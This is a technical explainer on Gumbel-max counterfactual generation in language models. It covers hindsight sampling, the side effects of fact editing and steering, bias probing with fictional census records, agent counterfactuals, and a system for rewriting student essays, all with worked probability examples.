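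Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, had applied the method to 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis to estimate how each would have fared under a different treatment policy. According to these counterfactuals, 10% of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. Individual cases showed that this was wrong. The new policy stopped treating patients with dangerously low blood sugar, because the statistical model behind it didn't include blood sugar. On a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (discharge), the new policy actually averaged −0.27 and the original one 0.31.

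Oberst and Sontag had to estimate their probabilities from patient records, and the counterfactuals inherited the errors. A language model computes its own probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them. Chatzi and colleagues describe how it writes with a structural causal model, a set of equations that fixes every variable once the noise is given:

$$d_i = f_D(s_{i-1}), \qquad t_i = f_T(d_i, u_i), \qquad s_i = s_{i-1} \circ t_i.$$

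At step *i*, the network *f*_D turns the text so far, *s*ᵢ₋₁, into a list of token probabilities *d*ᵢ. The sampler *f*_T uses these probabilities and the noise *u*ᵢ to choose a token *t*ᵢ, which is added to the end of the text. The counterfactual comes from editing the text at one step and rerunning the later steps with the same *u*. The trained network determines *f*_D, but the researcher has to choose *f*_T, because the probabilities alone don't determine the counterfactual.

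### The Gumbel-max trick

Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model, as Oberst and Sontag did. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, draw a number *u*ᵥ uniformly between 0 and 1 and turn it into Gumbel noise, *g*ᵥ = −log(−log *u*ᵥ). Then pick the token with the highest sum:

$$t = \arg\max_v \,(\log p_v + g_v).$$

It isn't obvious that this picks each token with the right probability. To see why it does, write *E*ᵥ for −log *u*ᵥ, which follows an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. The sum becomes

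$$\log p_v + g_v = \log p_v - \log E_v = -\log\frac{E_v}{p_v}.$$

The highest sum therefore belongs to the token with the smallest *E*ᵥ/*p*ᵥ. This is a race in which token *v* arrives at a random time, at rate *p*ᵥ. The chance that it arrives at time *t*, before all the others, is *p*ᵥ*e*^(−*p*ᵥ*t*) times the chance that none of the others has arrived yet. Adding this up over all times gives

$$\int_0^\infty p_v\, e^{-t\sum_w p_w}\,dt = \frac{p_v}{\sum_w p_w} = p_v.$$

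Logits work as well as log-probabilities in the Gumbel-max trick, because the two differ by the same constant for every token. The trick is much older than its use for counterfactuals. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) covers other uses, such as drawing several samples at once.

An example from Chatzi and colleagues shows what happens when the probabilities change but the noise doesn't. A model asked for its favourite colour answers that it is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "green" and replay the noise, the words "It is the color of the" probably stay, because they are about as likely after either colour. The last word is more likely to change, because its probabilities depend more on the colour. The probabilities and noise in this table are invented.

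| Token | Noise | Probability after "blue" | Sum | Probability after "green" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ocean | −0.2 | 0.35 | −1.25 | 0.04 | −3.42 |
| sky | 0.1 | 0.30 | −1.10 | 0.01 | −4.51 |
| sea | 1.2 | 0.25 | **−0.19** | 0.05 | −1.80 |
| trees | 0.9 | 0.10 | −1.40 | 0.90 | **0.79** |

The model sampled "sea" after "blue" because the noise added to "sea" was high, even though it was not the most likely word. After "green", the same noise is too small to make up for the low probability of "sea", so the model samples "trees".

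### Storing the generator's state

The Gumbel-max trick uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a story of 1,000 tokens uses 128 million random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues save the internal state of the random number generator before each token instead of storing all these numbers. The generator is deterministic, so they can regenerate the same noise from the saved state. Each state takes 16 integers in the software they used, or 16,000 integers for the 1,000-token story.

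Reusing the original random seed would not be enough, because the edited opening goes into the model as input and generation starts partway through the story. Restarting the random number generator from that seed would give the first new token the noise that originally produced the story's first word.

Storing the noise also doesn't guarantee that the model will compute the same logits. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes how the sums are rounded. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is sampled, and the rest of the text then changes too.

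LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, software for running language models, gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt in 50 trials in its normal mode. A new deterministic mode always gave the same output but was about 34% slower on average. This mode samples by adding Gumbel noise generated from a seed, so the Gumbel-max model describes how at least one widely available system chooses its tokens. On other systems, replaying the unedited text first is a sensible check. If the output changes, rounding errors may have caused some of the differences in the edited version.

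### Counterfactual stability

Keeping the noise fixed is only useful if the sampler responds to changed probabilities in a reasonable way. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition for this, which they call counterfactual stability. Suppose we observed outcome *i*, and a change moves the probabilities from *p* to *p*′. The counterfactual outcome may be some other *j* only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

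The outcome can switch from the observed *i* to *j* only if *j*'s probability has grown by a larger factor than *i*'s, or shrunk by a smaller one. If no other outcome meets this condition, the outcome stays the same.

The proof that the Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition takes three steps. Since we observed *i*, its sum was higher than *j*'s:

$$\log p_i + g_i > \log p_j + g_j.$$

If the counterfactual outcome is *j*, then with the new probabilities and the same noise,

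$$\log p'_i + g_i < \log p'_j + g_j.$$

Subtracting the first inequality from the second cancels the noise and leaves

$$\log\frac{p'_i}{p_i} < \log\frac{p'_j}{p_j},$$

which is the condition. The argument depends entirely on *g* being the same in both lines. With fresh noise nothing would cancel.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that a replay also gives the observed token a higher probability than a fresh draw would. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that this builds a preference for similar texts into the answer. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't show whether an unknown process works this way, but they defend stability by arguing that it matches our intuitions about cause and effect.

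### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and that a change makes them 0.3 and 0.7. A wins the race at first if *E*_A/0.6 is smaller than *E*_B/0.4, that is, if the ratio *E*_B/*E*_A is above 2/3. After the change, A wins only if the ratio is above 7/3. For two such waiting times, the probability that the ratio exceeds *r* is 1/(1 + *r*), so it is 0.6 for 2/3 and 0.3 for 7/3. These two thresholds give three cases.

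| *E*_B/*E*_A | Probability | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 0.4 | B | B |
| Between 2/3 and 7/3 | 0.3 | A | B |
| Above 7/3 | 0.3 | A | A |

If we observed A, one of the last two rows applies, and they are equally likely, so the counterfactual is B with probability 0.5. If we observed B, the counterfactual is also B. Running the model again with fresh noise would give B with probability 0.7, whatever we had observed.

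Averaged over what we might have observed, the counterfactuals have to agree with the interventional probability of B, and they do:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7.$$

Fresh noise passes this check too, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7. So the check can reveal a mistake in the calculation, but we can't use it to decide which account of the noise is right.

With only two outcomes, stability alone determines the answer, without assuming Gumbel noise. B must stay B, so A must switch to B with probability 0.5 for B's total probability to reach 0.7. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a model whose refusal rate rises from 40% to 60%. If a single token decides between complying and refusing, exactly a third of the complying runs switch to refusal, the lowest share that the rates allow.

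### Inverse transform sampling

The choice of sampler matters when there are three or more tokens to choose from. A common alternative, inverse transform sampling, uses one random number per step. It puts the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the random number.

Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes where this goes wrong.

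| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Suppose we observed outcome 2, so the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, outcome 1 has zero probability and the others shift down, so the range from 0.25 to 0.5 now corresponds to outcome 3. The counterfactual is therefore outcome 3, even though its probability fell and outcome 2's stayed the same. If we had put outcome 4 before outcome 3, the counterfactual would have been outcome 4. The order doesn't affect the probabilities, so we can't determine which order to use from the model's behaviour.

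Stability rules out outcome 3 here. In the Gumbel-max model, the observed and counterfactual outcomes are both 2 if *E*ⱼ/*E*₂ is larger than both *p*ⱼ/*p*₂ and *p*′ⱼ/*p*′₂ for every other outcome *j*. This happens in about 77% of the cases where we observed outcome 2, and in the remaining 23% the counterfactual is outcome 4.

### How similar the texts are

To test this on real text, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct answer 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. In each answer, they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. They regenerated everything after the replaced token, once with fresh noise and once with the original noise. This gave 4,000 comparisons for each method. They measured similarity by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for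 length.

Texts generated by the Gumbel-max model with the original noise were closer to the originals, on average, than texts generated with fresh noise. Inverse transform sampling fell in between. This fits the theory, because inverse transform sampling keeps the noise but can switch to a different token even when that token has not become more likely relative to the original one.

The result confirms that the method behaves as its design implies, but not that the counterfactuals are right, since a sampler that copied the original text would have an edit distance of zero. The comparison also depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks its most likely token, so the noise hardly matters and the two methods should give nearly the same text.

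Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to *p*. Chatzi and colleagues warn that stability may then fail. Suppose a system keeps the top two of these three tokens:

| Token | Before | After | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
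| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.40 |

Before the change, the system chooses between A and B, and we observe B. Afterwards it chooses between B and C. C's noise may be very high, which made no difference while C was excluded, so C can now win. But B's probability grew by a larger factor than C's, so stability requires the outcome to remain B. The violation disappears if we use the probabilities after exclusion, because C's probability then rises from zero.

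In tests at a temperature of 0.6, Chatzi and colleagues found that reusing the original noise still brought the texts closer to the originals under both top-*k* and top-*p* sampling.

### Looking for bias in fictional people

Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They asked Llama 3 three times for census data on 50 fictional people, got 127 people in all, and dropped those with an income of zero, leaving 114. Each record starts with the person's name, age and sex. Citizenship, race and ethnicity come next, followed by whether the person is married and how many children they have, then their job, their income and finally their education. They then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record with the original sampling noise.

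Most of the men would have had lower incomes as women. Some of the women would have had higher incomes as men, and others lower. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities. For every race, switching to at least one other race would have significantly changed the average level of education. But six racial categories allow 30 possible switches, so a few large differences in education could arise by chance among 114 people.

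In the version published in 2025, Chatzi and colleagues added a second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, and distinguished the direct effect of sex on income from the total effect. To measure the direct effect, they kept everything between sex and income in the record, including occupation, and regenerated only the text from income onward. To measure the total effect, they let those details change too. If changing a woman to a man also makes the person an engineer, any rise in income due to the new occupation counts towards the total effect but not the direct one.

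In an example from a tutorial by MPI-SWS, where the researchers work, the model generated men and women with the same median income, but the women would have had higher incomes if they had been men. A simple comparison of the two groups would miss this effect. This is possible if the women differed from the men in some other way that raised their incomes, such as age.

A claim like this about a group doesn't require the original noise, because the noise that produced the rest of a woman's record is independent of how the record began. If someone changed "female" to "male" and regenerated each record many times with fresh noise, the average income would be the same as with the original noise, just as the probability of B was 0.7 either way.

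The order of the record also affects what the experiment measures, because the name comes before the sex and so stays the same when the sex changes. If a record about a man called David becomes one about a woman called David, the model may still treat the person partly as a man, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of sex.

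## Rewriting an observed sentence as an edited model would have written it

Chatzi and colleagues change a word in a story and save the sampling noise while the model is writing. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues instead change the model, by editing its weights or hidden states, and start from a finished sentence whose noise nobody recorded. To find out how the edited model would have written that sentence, they infer noise that could have produced it and replay that noise in the edited model.

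### Hindsight sampling

In the Gumbel-max model, each token in the sentence was chosen because it had the highest sum of logit and noise. Seeing the token therefore rules out all noise values that would have led to a different choice. Hindsight sampling draws at random from the values that remain. There is a direct way to do this in one try. Drawing noise repeatedly until it produces the observed token would also work, but for a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 it would take 100,000 tries on average.

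Let *w* be the observed token at some position, and let *ℓ*ᵥ be the logit the original model gives token *v*, given the original text before that position. Each *u* below is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.

1. **Draw the winning token's total score:**

$$M = \log\sum_v e^{\ell_v} - \log(-\log u).$$

2. **Draw a score for every other token, truncated so that it falls below *M*:**

$$S_v = \ell_v - \log\big(e^{\ell_v - M} - \log u_v\big).$$

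3. **Subtract the logits to get the noise.** This gives *g*_w = *M* − *ℓ*_w for the observed token and *g*ᵥ = *S*ᵥ − *ℓ*ᵥ for the others.
4. **Replay the noise.** After doing this for every position, give the edited model the same prompt. At each position, add the inferred noise to the edited model's logits and pick the token with the highest sum.
5. **Use fresh noise past the original length.** The observed sentence contains no information about the noise at later positions.

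The first step doesn't use the identity of the winning token because the winning time has the same distribution whichever token wins. In the race where each token *v* arrives at rate *p*ᵥ, the probability density of *w* arriving first, at time *t*, is *p*_w*e*^(−*t*). The first factor depends only on the token and the second only on the time, so the winner and the winning time are independent.

The second step works because exponential waiting times have no memory. If a token hasn't arrived by the winning time *T*, its remaining wait has the same distribution as a new one. We can therefore write the first three steps more simply as

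$$E_w = p_w T, \qquad E_v = p_v T + E'_v, \qquad g = -\log E,$$

where *T* and every *E*′ᵥ are fresh exponential draws.

In the fourth step, the edited model takes its own new text as input, not the original. Once one token has changed, the edited model's logits can differ from the original model's because of both the edit and the different text. A good test of the code is to replay the inferred noise in the unedited model, which should return the original sentence exactly.

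### One step with three tokens

Suppose a sentence about a museum ends with "Paris", and the only other candidates are "London" and "Rome". The original model gives Paris a probability of 0.7, London 0.2 and Rome 0.1. The edited model gives Paris 0.2, London 0.2 and Rome 0.6. The logits in the table below are the logarithms of these probabilities.

Suppose the first step draws a winning score of 0.40, and the second draws scores of −1.70 for "London" and −1.10 for "Rome". Subtracting the original logits from these scores gives the noise, and adding the edited logits to the noise gives the new scores.

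| Token | Original logit | Drawn score | Inferred noise | Edited logit | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.36 | **0.40** | 0.76 | −1.61 | −0.85 |
| London | −1.61 | −1.70 | −0.09 | −1.61 | −1.70 |
| Rome | −2.30 | −1.10 | 1.20 | −0.51 | **0.69** |

The edited model produces "Rome". The noise for "Rome" was already higher than the noise for "Paris", but not by enough to offset the much higher score the original model gave "Paris".

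Over all noise values that could have produced the observed "Paris", the counterfactual is "Rome" with probability 61.9%, "Paris" with 28.6% and "London" with 9.5%. Sampling from the edited model with fresh noise would give 60%, 20% and 20%. "Paris" is more likely in the counterfactual because its noise must have been high enough for it to be selected originally, and "London" is less likely because its noise must have been low enough for it not to be.

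To make a claim about a particular sentence, one should infer the noise several times and report how often each result appears. One draw per sentence is enough for an average over many sentences that the model wrote itself, because hindsight sampling then gives pairs of original and rewritten sentences with the same distribution as recording the noise would have given.

### Texts with no maximum length

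A structural causal model normally has a fixed, finite set of variables. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, so the number of positions has no upper limit, and each position needs its own noise. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore extend the definition to infinitely many variables.

The extension needs care because an infinite set of equations may not have a unique solution. If each variable equals the next one, for example, the variables can all take any shared value. Left-to-right generation avoids this problem because each token depends only on its own noise and the finitely many tokens before it, so we can compute the token at any position by starting from the first.

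### Four kinds of edit on 500 Wikipedia openings

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA3-8b. They compared the original models with versions changed in four ways:

- **Fact editing** with MEMIT, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues that rewrites some of a model's weights to change a stored fact, such as the city where the Louvre is.
- **Truthfulness steering**, which shifts hidden states in a direction associated with true answers while the model is writing.
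- **Gender steering** with MiMiC, the map between male and female biographies.
- **Instruction tuning**, which trains the whole model further so that it follows users' requests.

They took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences as prompts and had the original model continue each by up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise, replayed it in the changed model, and measured the length-normalized edit distance between the two continuations. For MEMIT, the distance was about 10 to 15%. They conclude that common intervention techniques have considerable undesired side effects.

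MEMIT provides the clearest test of this conclusion. Very few Wikipedia sentences concern the Louvre, so a perfect edit of its location would leave nearly all the continuations unchanged. The other three changes are meant to have broader effects. Instruction tuning is supposed to change how a model writes, and gender steering should change the pronouns in a sentence about a person. A large edit distance for these methods includes both intended effects and side effects, and someone would have to read the pairs to tell them apart.

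It isn't surprising that MEMIT affects unrelated text. In each layer it edits, a weight matrix turns one vector, called a key, into another. To store one new fact, MEMIT adds a matrix to these weights, and the output for any key *k* changes by

$$\Delta k = r\,\big(k_*^{\top}(C + k_* k_*^{\top})^{-1}k\big).$$

Here *k*\* is the key for "Louvre", *r* is the change needed to store the new fact, and *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. The expression in brackets is a number that the formula keeps small for typical keys, but it is rarely exactly zero. The edit therefore adds a small multiple of *r* almost everywhere, which shifts the logits slightly. The sampled token changes only where the two highest sums were close enough for this shift to reverse their order.

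### How one changed token inflates the distance

A single changed token can alter everything after it. If an edit replaces the fifth of 25 tokens and the model then writes something entirely different, the edit distance is 21 tokens out of 25, or 84%. The same replacement at the 24th token gives a distance of only 8%, although the edit did the same thing in both cases.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter for the MEMIT result, assuming each new token has the same small chance of changing until the two texts first differ. The table gives the average distance for 25 tokens if either all or half of the tokens from the first change onwards differ.

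| Chance of change per token | Texts with no change | Distance if all later tokens differ | Distance if half differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 6% | 3% |
| 1% | 78% | 12% | 6% |
| 2% | 60% | 22% | 11% |
| 5% | 28% | 45% | 23% |

MEMIT's distance of 10 to 15% would therefore fit a chance of roughly 1 to 3% per token that the text first changes there. Under these assumptions, many texts would be unchanged and the rest would differ a lot, so the average wouldn't describe a typical text. The distance would also grow with length. If all tokens after the first change differ, a 1% chance per token would give a distance of 12% for 25 tokens but 37% for 100, so distances measured on short and long continuations can't be compared.

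Whether this side effect is considerable depends on what the edit is for. It matters to someone who wants to change one fact and leave the model otherwise the same, because a sizeable minority of unrelated paragraphs come out differently. But edit distance gives the same weight to replacing "film" with "movie" as to replacing a correct date with a wrong one, so it doesn't show whether MEMIT made the model less accurate or less fluent.

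The choice of sampling procedure could also partly explain the changes, but only up to a limit. Let *d* be the share of probability that an edit moves from some tokens to others at one step. Any procedure that samples correctly from both models must change the token at least a fraction *d* of the time. The Gumbel-max model changes it at most 2*d*/(1 + *d*) of the time, which is just under twice the minimum for a small edit. If 2% of tokens change at the first step where they could, the edit must have moved at least about 1% of the probability. In that case, the edit does have side effects on the model's probabilities, even if another procedure would have changed fewer of the texts.

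Even so, keeping the noise makes such a small effect visible. With fresh noise, the continuations would have differed almost completely even without an edit, and Ravfogel and colleagues would have needed far more text to detect a change of 1 or 2% per token.

### Baselines that would separate the edit from its consequences

To measure the edit's direct effect, researchers could give the edited model the original text up to each position, replay the noise and record whether it picks a different token. The share of tokens that change measures how often the edit alters a choice, without counting the later changes that choice would cause. Comparing the original and edited models' probabilities at each position would measure the same effect with less randomness, since it needs no noise.

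Another baseline would measure how the first changed token affects the rest of the text. Suppose the original model wrote "The band released its first album in 1994 and toured Europe", while the edited model wrote "in 1996 and broke up a year later". Researchers could give the original model the edited text through "1996" and have it continue with the same noise. If it also writes that the band broke up, the edit directly changed only the year, and the rest followed from that. If it writes that the band toured Europe, the edit must have directly affected the later words too. This baseline combines the single-token replacement used in Chatzi and colleagues' experiments with a comparison of two models.

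Neither of these baselines shows whether the damage is specific to MEMIT. Any change to a model's weights will alter some tokens, so we also need a random change of the same size. We could match the size of the weight change, but matching the average change in the logits would be fairer, because random weight changes may do much more harm than a change designed to spare ordinary text. Hao and Linzen's experiment with random directions in BERT illustrates how large that harm can be. If the random edit caused the same distance as MEMIT, that would suggest that the texts are sensitive to small disturbances in general.

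Finally, comparing two continuations that the unedited model wrote from the same prompt with independent noise would show how large the distance gets when they share only the prompt. Some words would match by chance, so this baseline would be below 100%. A distance of 12% is larger relative to a baseline of 60% than to one of 90%.

### Moving the Louvre to Rome

The second experiment tests whether an edit has its intended effect. Ravfogel and colleagues took 75 sentences that place the Louvre in Paris and generated their counterfactuals under a model that had been edited with MEMIT to place the museum in Rome. The new version mentions Rome in 41 cases (54.6%). With so few sentences, the true rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 65%.

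This result is compatible with better results on standard tests, though it looks low for an edit meant to replace one fact with another. Those tests often count an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. A model that gives "Rome" a probability of 0.5 and "Paris" 0.3 would pass, but it would write "Rome" only half the time when generating text.

The remaining 45% can include different kinds of failure. The model may still output "Paris", perhaps because other words in the sentence, such as "French" or "Seine", make it likely. In that case the edit was too weak. The model may also have changed an earlier word and continued on a different topic without naming any city, which is a side effect of the kind the first experiment measures. Counting these separately would show which is more common.

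Holding the noise fixed probably contributes little to the 54.6%. Suppose the original model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.95 in such sentences. Seeing "Paris" tells us very little about the noise, because almost any noise would have produced it. If the edited model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.55 in the same context, the counterfactual has a probability between 0.53 and 0.58 of being "Rome". The result would be nearly the same with fresh noise, so it mostly supports an interventional claim about how often the edited model produces "Rome". Fixed noise matters more for the rest of the sentence, where the original model could easily have produced other words.

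The count also doesn't measure whether the rest of the sentence stayed the same. A sentence that moves the museum to Rome and also changes its opening date counts as a success. In Canby and colleagues' terms, the 54.6% measures completeness but not selectivity. Combining the two experiments could measure selectivity too, by counting the changed words unrelated to location in the 41 sentences that mention Rome.

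### What the noise means for a sentence the model did not write

Hindsight sampling works on any sentence to which the model gives a probability above zero, including one written by a person. But a person doesn't add Gumbel noise to logits, so there is no original noise to recover. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes the language model as a proxy for the process that produced such text. The inferred noise is the noise with which the model *would* have produced the sentence. The counterfactual therefore shows what the edited model would have written instead, assuming the original model wrote the sentence. It doesn't show what the person would have written under different circumstances.

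If the original model wrote the observed sentences, their counterfactuals match the edited model's ordinary output on average. In the example with three cities, 70% of them contain "Paris", 20% "London" and 10% "Rome". Averages over counterfactuals of human sentences don't describe what the edited model normally writes. If an author always writes "Paris", for example, "London" appears in 9.5% of the counterfactuals, although the edited model gives it a probability of 20%.

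Unusual words make the effect of the inferred noise particularly visible. If the observed token had a probability of 1 in 100,000, its noise must have been about 11.5 higher than its winning score, since the noise had to make up for a very low logit. When we replay this noise in the edited model, the rare word gets the same large bonus. The probability that the observed token *w* stays is

$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max\!\left(p_j,\ p'_j\,\dfrac{p_w}{p'_w}\right)},$$

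where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities before and after the change. If the probability of *w* itself hasn't changed, this reduces to 1/(1 + *d*), with *d* again the share of probability that moved. For *d* = 0.1, the word stays about 91% of the time, whether its probability was 0.5 or 0.00001. With fresh noise, the rare word would almost never come back.

The bonus for the original word is reasonable while the two texts are aligned, because the edit gives little reason to drop the word. After they diverge, the bonus can put the word where it doesn't belong. Suppose the original has "sfumato", a painting technique, as its twelfth token, and the rewritten sentence is about something else by then. If the word is 100 times less likely in the new context, it still appears there about 1% of the time, far more often than the model would normally produce it.

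A model's own text contains such surprises about as often as its probabilities imply, so the noise inferred from many sentences together looks like ordinary Gumbel noise. Human text may contain more of them if the model predicts the author poorly, as it might with an old-fashioned style or a specialised subject. The noise inferred for the observed words is then too high on average, because it reflects the model's errors as well as whatever was arbitrary in the author's choices. Replaying this noise preserves the author's words one position at a time, but it doesn't make the edited model any better at writing in the author's style.

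A similar mismatch can occur with machine-written text if the temperature or the rules for excluding unlikely tokens are unknown. If researchers infer the noise from the model's unadjusted probabilities, they get values that the system never used, which makes the counterfactual wrong too. For text from the same model, they can avoid this by applying the original settings both when they infer the noise and when they replay it. For text from an unknown source, they can only check how probable the text is under their model before interpreting the result.

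## Fixed-noise methods for agents, student essays and model comparison

Researchers have used fixed sampling noise for several purposes, not all of which require a true counterfactual. To judge whether a software agent would have caused harm in another situation, we need a counterfactual that is true of that agent. A teacher who wants to show a student a better version of the student's essay only needs a text close to the original. Someone comparing two models only needs a more precise estimate from the same number of samples.

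### When the same token means something else

A language model agent acts by writing text, for example the number of an option in a game. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues imagine an agent that meets a bear in the woods. It can face the bear (1), hide (2) or run away (3), and it writes "2". The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if a lion had approached it in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion and the other two options are cautious.

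Suppose the agent's three options have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the woods, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the jungle. Replaying the noise from the woods in the jungle favours "2", because the noise for "2" was high enough for the agent to pick it in the woods.

| Choice in the jungle | Fresh noise | Token replay | Abstract counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cautious) | 30% | 15% | 37.5% |
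| 2 (faces the lion) | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| 3 (cautious) | 30% | 5% | 37.5% |

According to token replay, an agent that hid from the bear would probably have faced the lion. Pona and colleagues avoid this by reasoning about what an action means, such as whether it is cautious. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, ignoring which token expressed it.
2. Use that noise to find the meaning in the new situation. In the example, the probability of a cautious choice falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so a cautious agent stays cautious with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%.
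3. Choose an action *a*′ with the resulting meaning *y*′, weighted by how likely the model is to take it in the new situation *s*′:

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}.$$

The method needs many samples from the model but not its logits. Pona and colleagues prove that its results, averaged over the noise, match the model's ordinary behaviour in the new situation.

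In their formulas, the noise in step 1 affects only how an action is labelled. If fixed annotations determine the label, as in their game experiments, this noise has no effect and the method should give the same result as a fresh run. They nevertheless report that the noise shifts the probabilities, which the formulas don't explain. They probably treat the choice of meaning as a single Gumbel-max draw, as the table above does.

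### Keeping professions and emotions the same

The game experiments use MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels such as "physical harm". Pona and colleagues give only selected examples of the results. After the agent had chosen a harmful option in one scene, their method made harmful options in another scene more likely, while token replay favoured the option with the same number as the one chosen. When the new scene had more options than the original, they set the missing noise to zero for token replay. This slightly disadvantages the extra options, since 63% of Gumbel values are above zero. Drawing fresh noise for those options would avoid the problem.

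They also ran two larger tests on generated text. In one, they used MiMiC to steer GPT2-XL from male towards female biographies, and in the other, they replaced the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment. The table shows how often the most likely meaning of the text changed. The meaning was either a label from a trained classifier or a topic from a list generated by GPT-4o-mini.

| Text and model | Meaning | Token replay | Abstract counterfactual |
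|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Profession | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Topic | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Emotion | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Topic | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotion | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Topic | 67% | 41% |

The method generates text using the same labels that the test uses to evaluate it, so the low rates mainly confirm that the method works as designed. The labels can also be wrong. In the paper's example of a journalist whose profession changes under token replay, the classifier labels the new subject an attorney. She has a law degree, but her current job is managing editor of a weekly column.

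A more informative measure of token replay is how often it made the observed topic more likely than a fresh run did. On the Reddit comments, this happened in only 47–48% of cases, and we would expect about half if the replayed noise carried no information about the topic. For professions, the figure was 59%.

Ravfogel and colleagues instead wanted to find out what else a gender edit changes. They treat a changed profession as a result, which a method that preserves the profession would hide.

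### Rewriting a student's essay

*Gumbel Machine*, by McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, describes a system that shows students an improved version of their own writing. Its prompt contains a scoring rubric, the student's text and a target score. The system uses hindsight sampling to infer noise with which a language model would have written the student's text. It then changes the target score and replays the noise, multiplied by a number *β*:

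$$t = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + \beta g_v).$$

A larger *β* keeps the new text closer to the original. Suppose the student's word has a logit of 2 and inferred noise of 4, while a more common word has a logit of 5 and noise of −0.5. With *β* = 1, the student's word is chosen because it scores 6 and the common word scores 4.5. With *β* = 0.1, the scores are 2.4 and 4.95, so the common word is chosen instead.

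In this example, the student's word isn't chosen even though the logits haven't changed. So when *β* is below 1, replaying the noise may not return the original text even with the same prompt, and the result is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. The procedure is equivalent to inferring the noise at temperature 1 and replaying it at temperature *β*.

McNichols and colleagues also simplify hindsight sampling, and their version excludes some noise values that could have produced the text. If the student's word was already the model's most likely choice, their version always gives it positive noise. But 37% of ordinary Gumbel values are negative, and many of those would have produced the same word.

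These shortcuts would matter for a claim about what the student would have written. McNichols and colleagues don't make that claim, and they acknowledge that real students plan, revise and make changes in several places at once.

### How well the rewritten essays scored

They tested the system on summaries by school students and essays by university students learning English. They first trained the model on student texts with their scores, then trained it to prefer texts with the requested score over texts with a different one. Similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the character-level edit distance to the length of the longer text. Score agreement measures how well the target score matches the score from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This scorer's agreement with human scorers was 0.62 on the summaries and 0.60 on the essays.

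The table gives similarity followed by score agreement, all for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Summaries | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for minimal edits | 0.314 / 0.183 | 0.305 / 0.188 |
| Prompt with examples of each score | 0.308 / 0.327 | 0.330 / 0.264 |
| Prompt to find and replace phrases | 0.498 / 0.103 | 0.308 / 0.325 |
| Noise replay without training | 0.560 / 0.168 | 0.402 / 0.148 |
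| Training without noise replay | 0.324 / 0.688 | 0.224 / 0.608 |
| Training and noise replay | 0.391 / 0.668 | 0.477 / 0.404 |

The improvement in score agreement came from training. Adding noise replay to the trained model made the texts more similar to the originals. It reduced score agreement only slightly on the summaries, but by a third on the essays. The full system used *β* = 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays.

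The replayed noise also depends on having the student's text in the prompt. With an untrained model and *β* = 1, average similarity was 0.612 when the prompt included the text and 0.331 when it didn't.

Four people with English teaching experience each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, one from the full system and one from the minimal-edit prompt. They judged the system's version more similar to the original in 64 cases and the prompt's version in 39, with 97 ties. They showed no clear preference about which was more useful (88 to 78).

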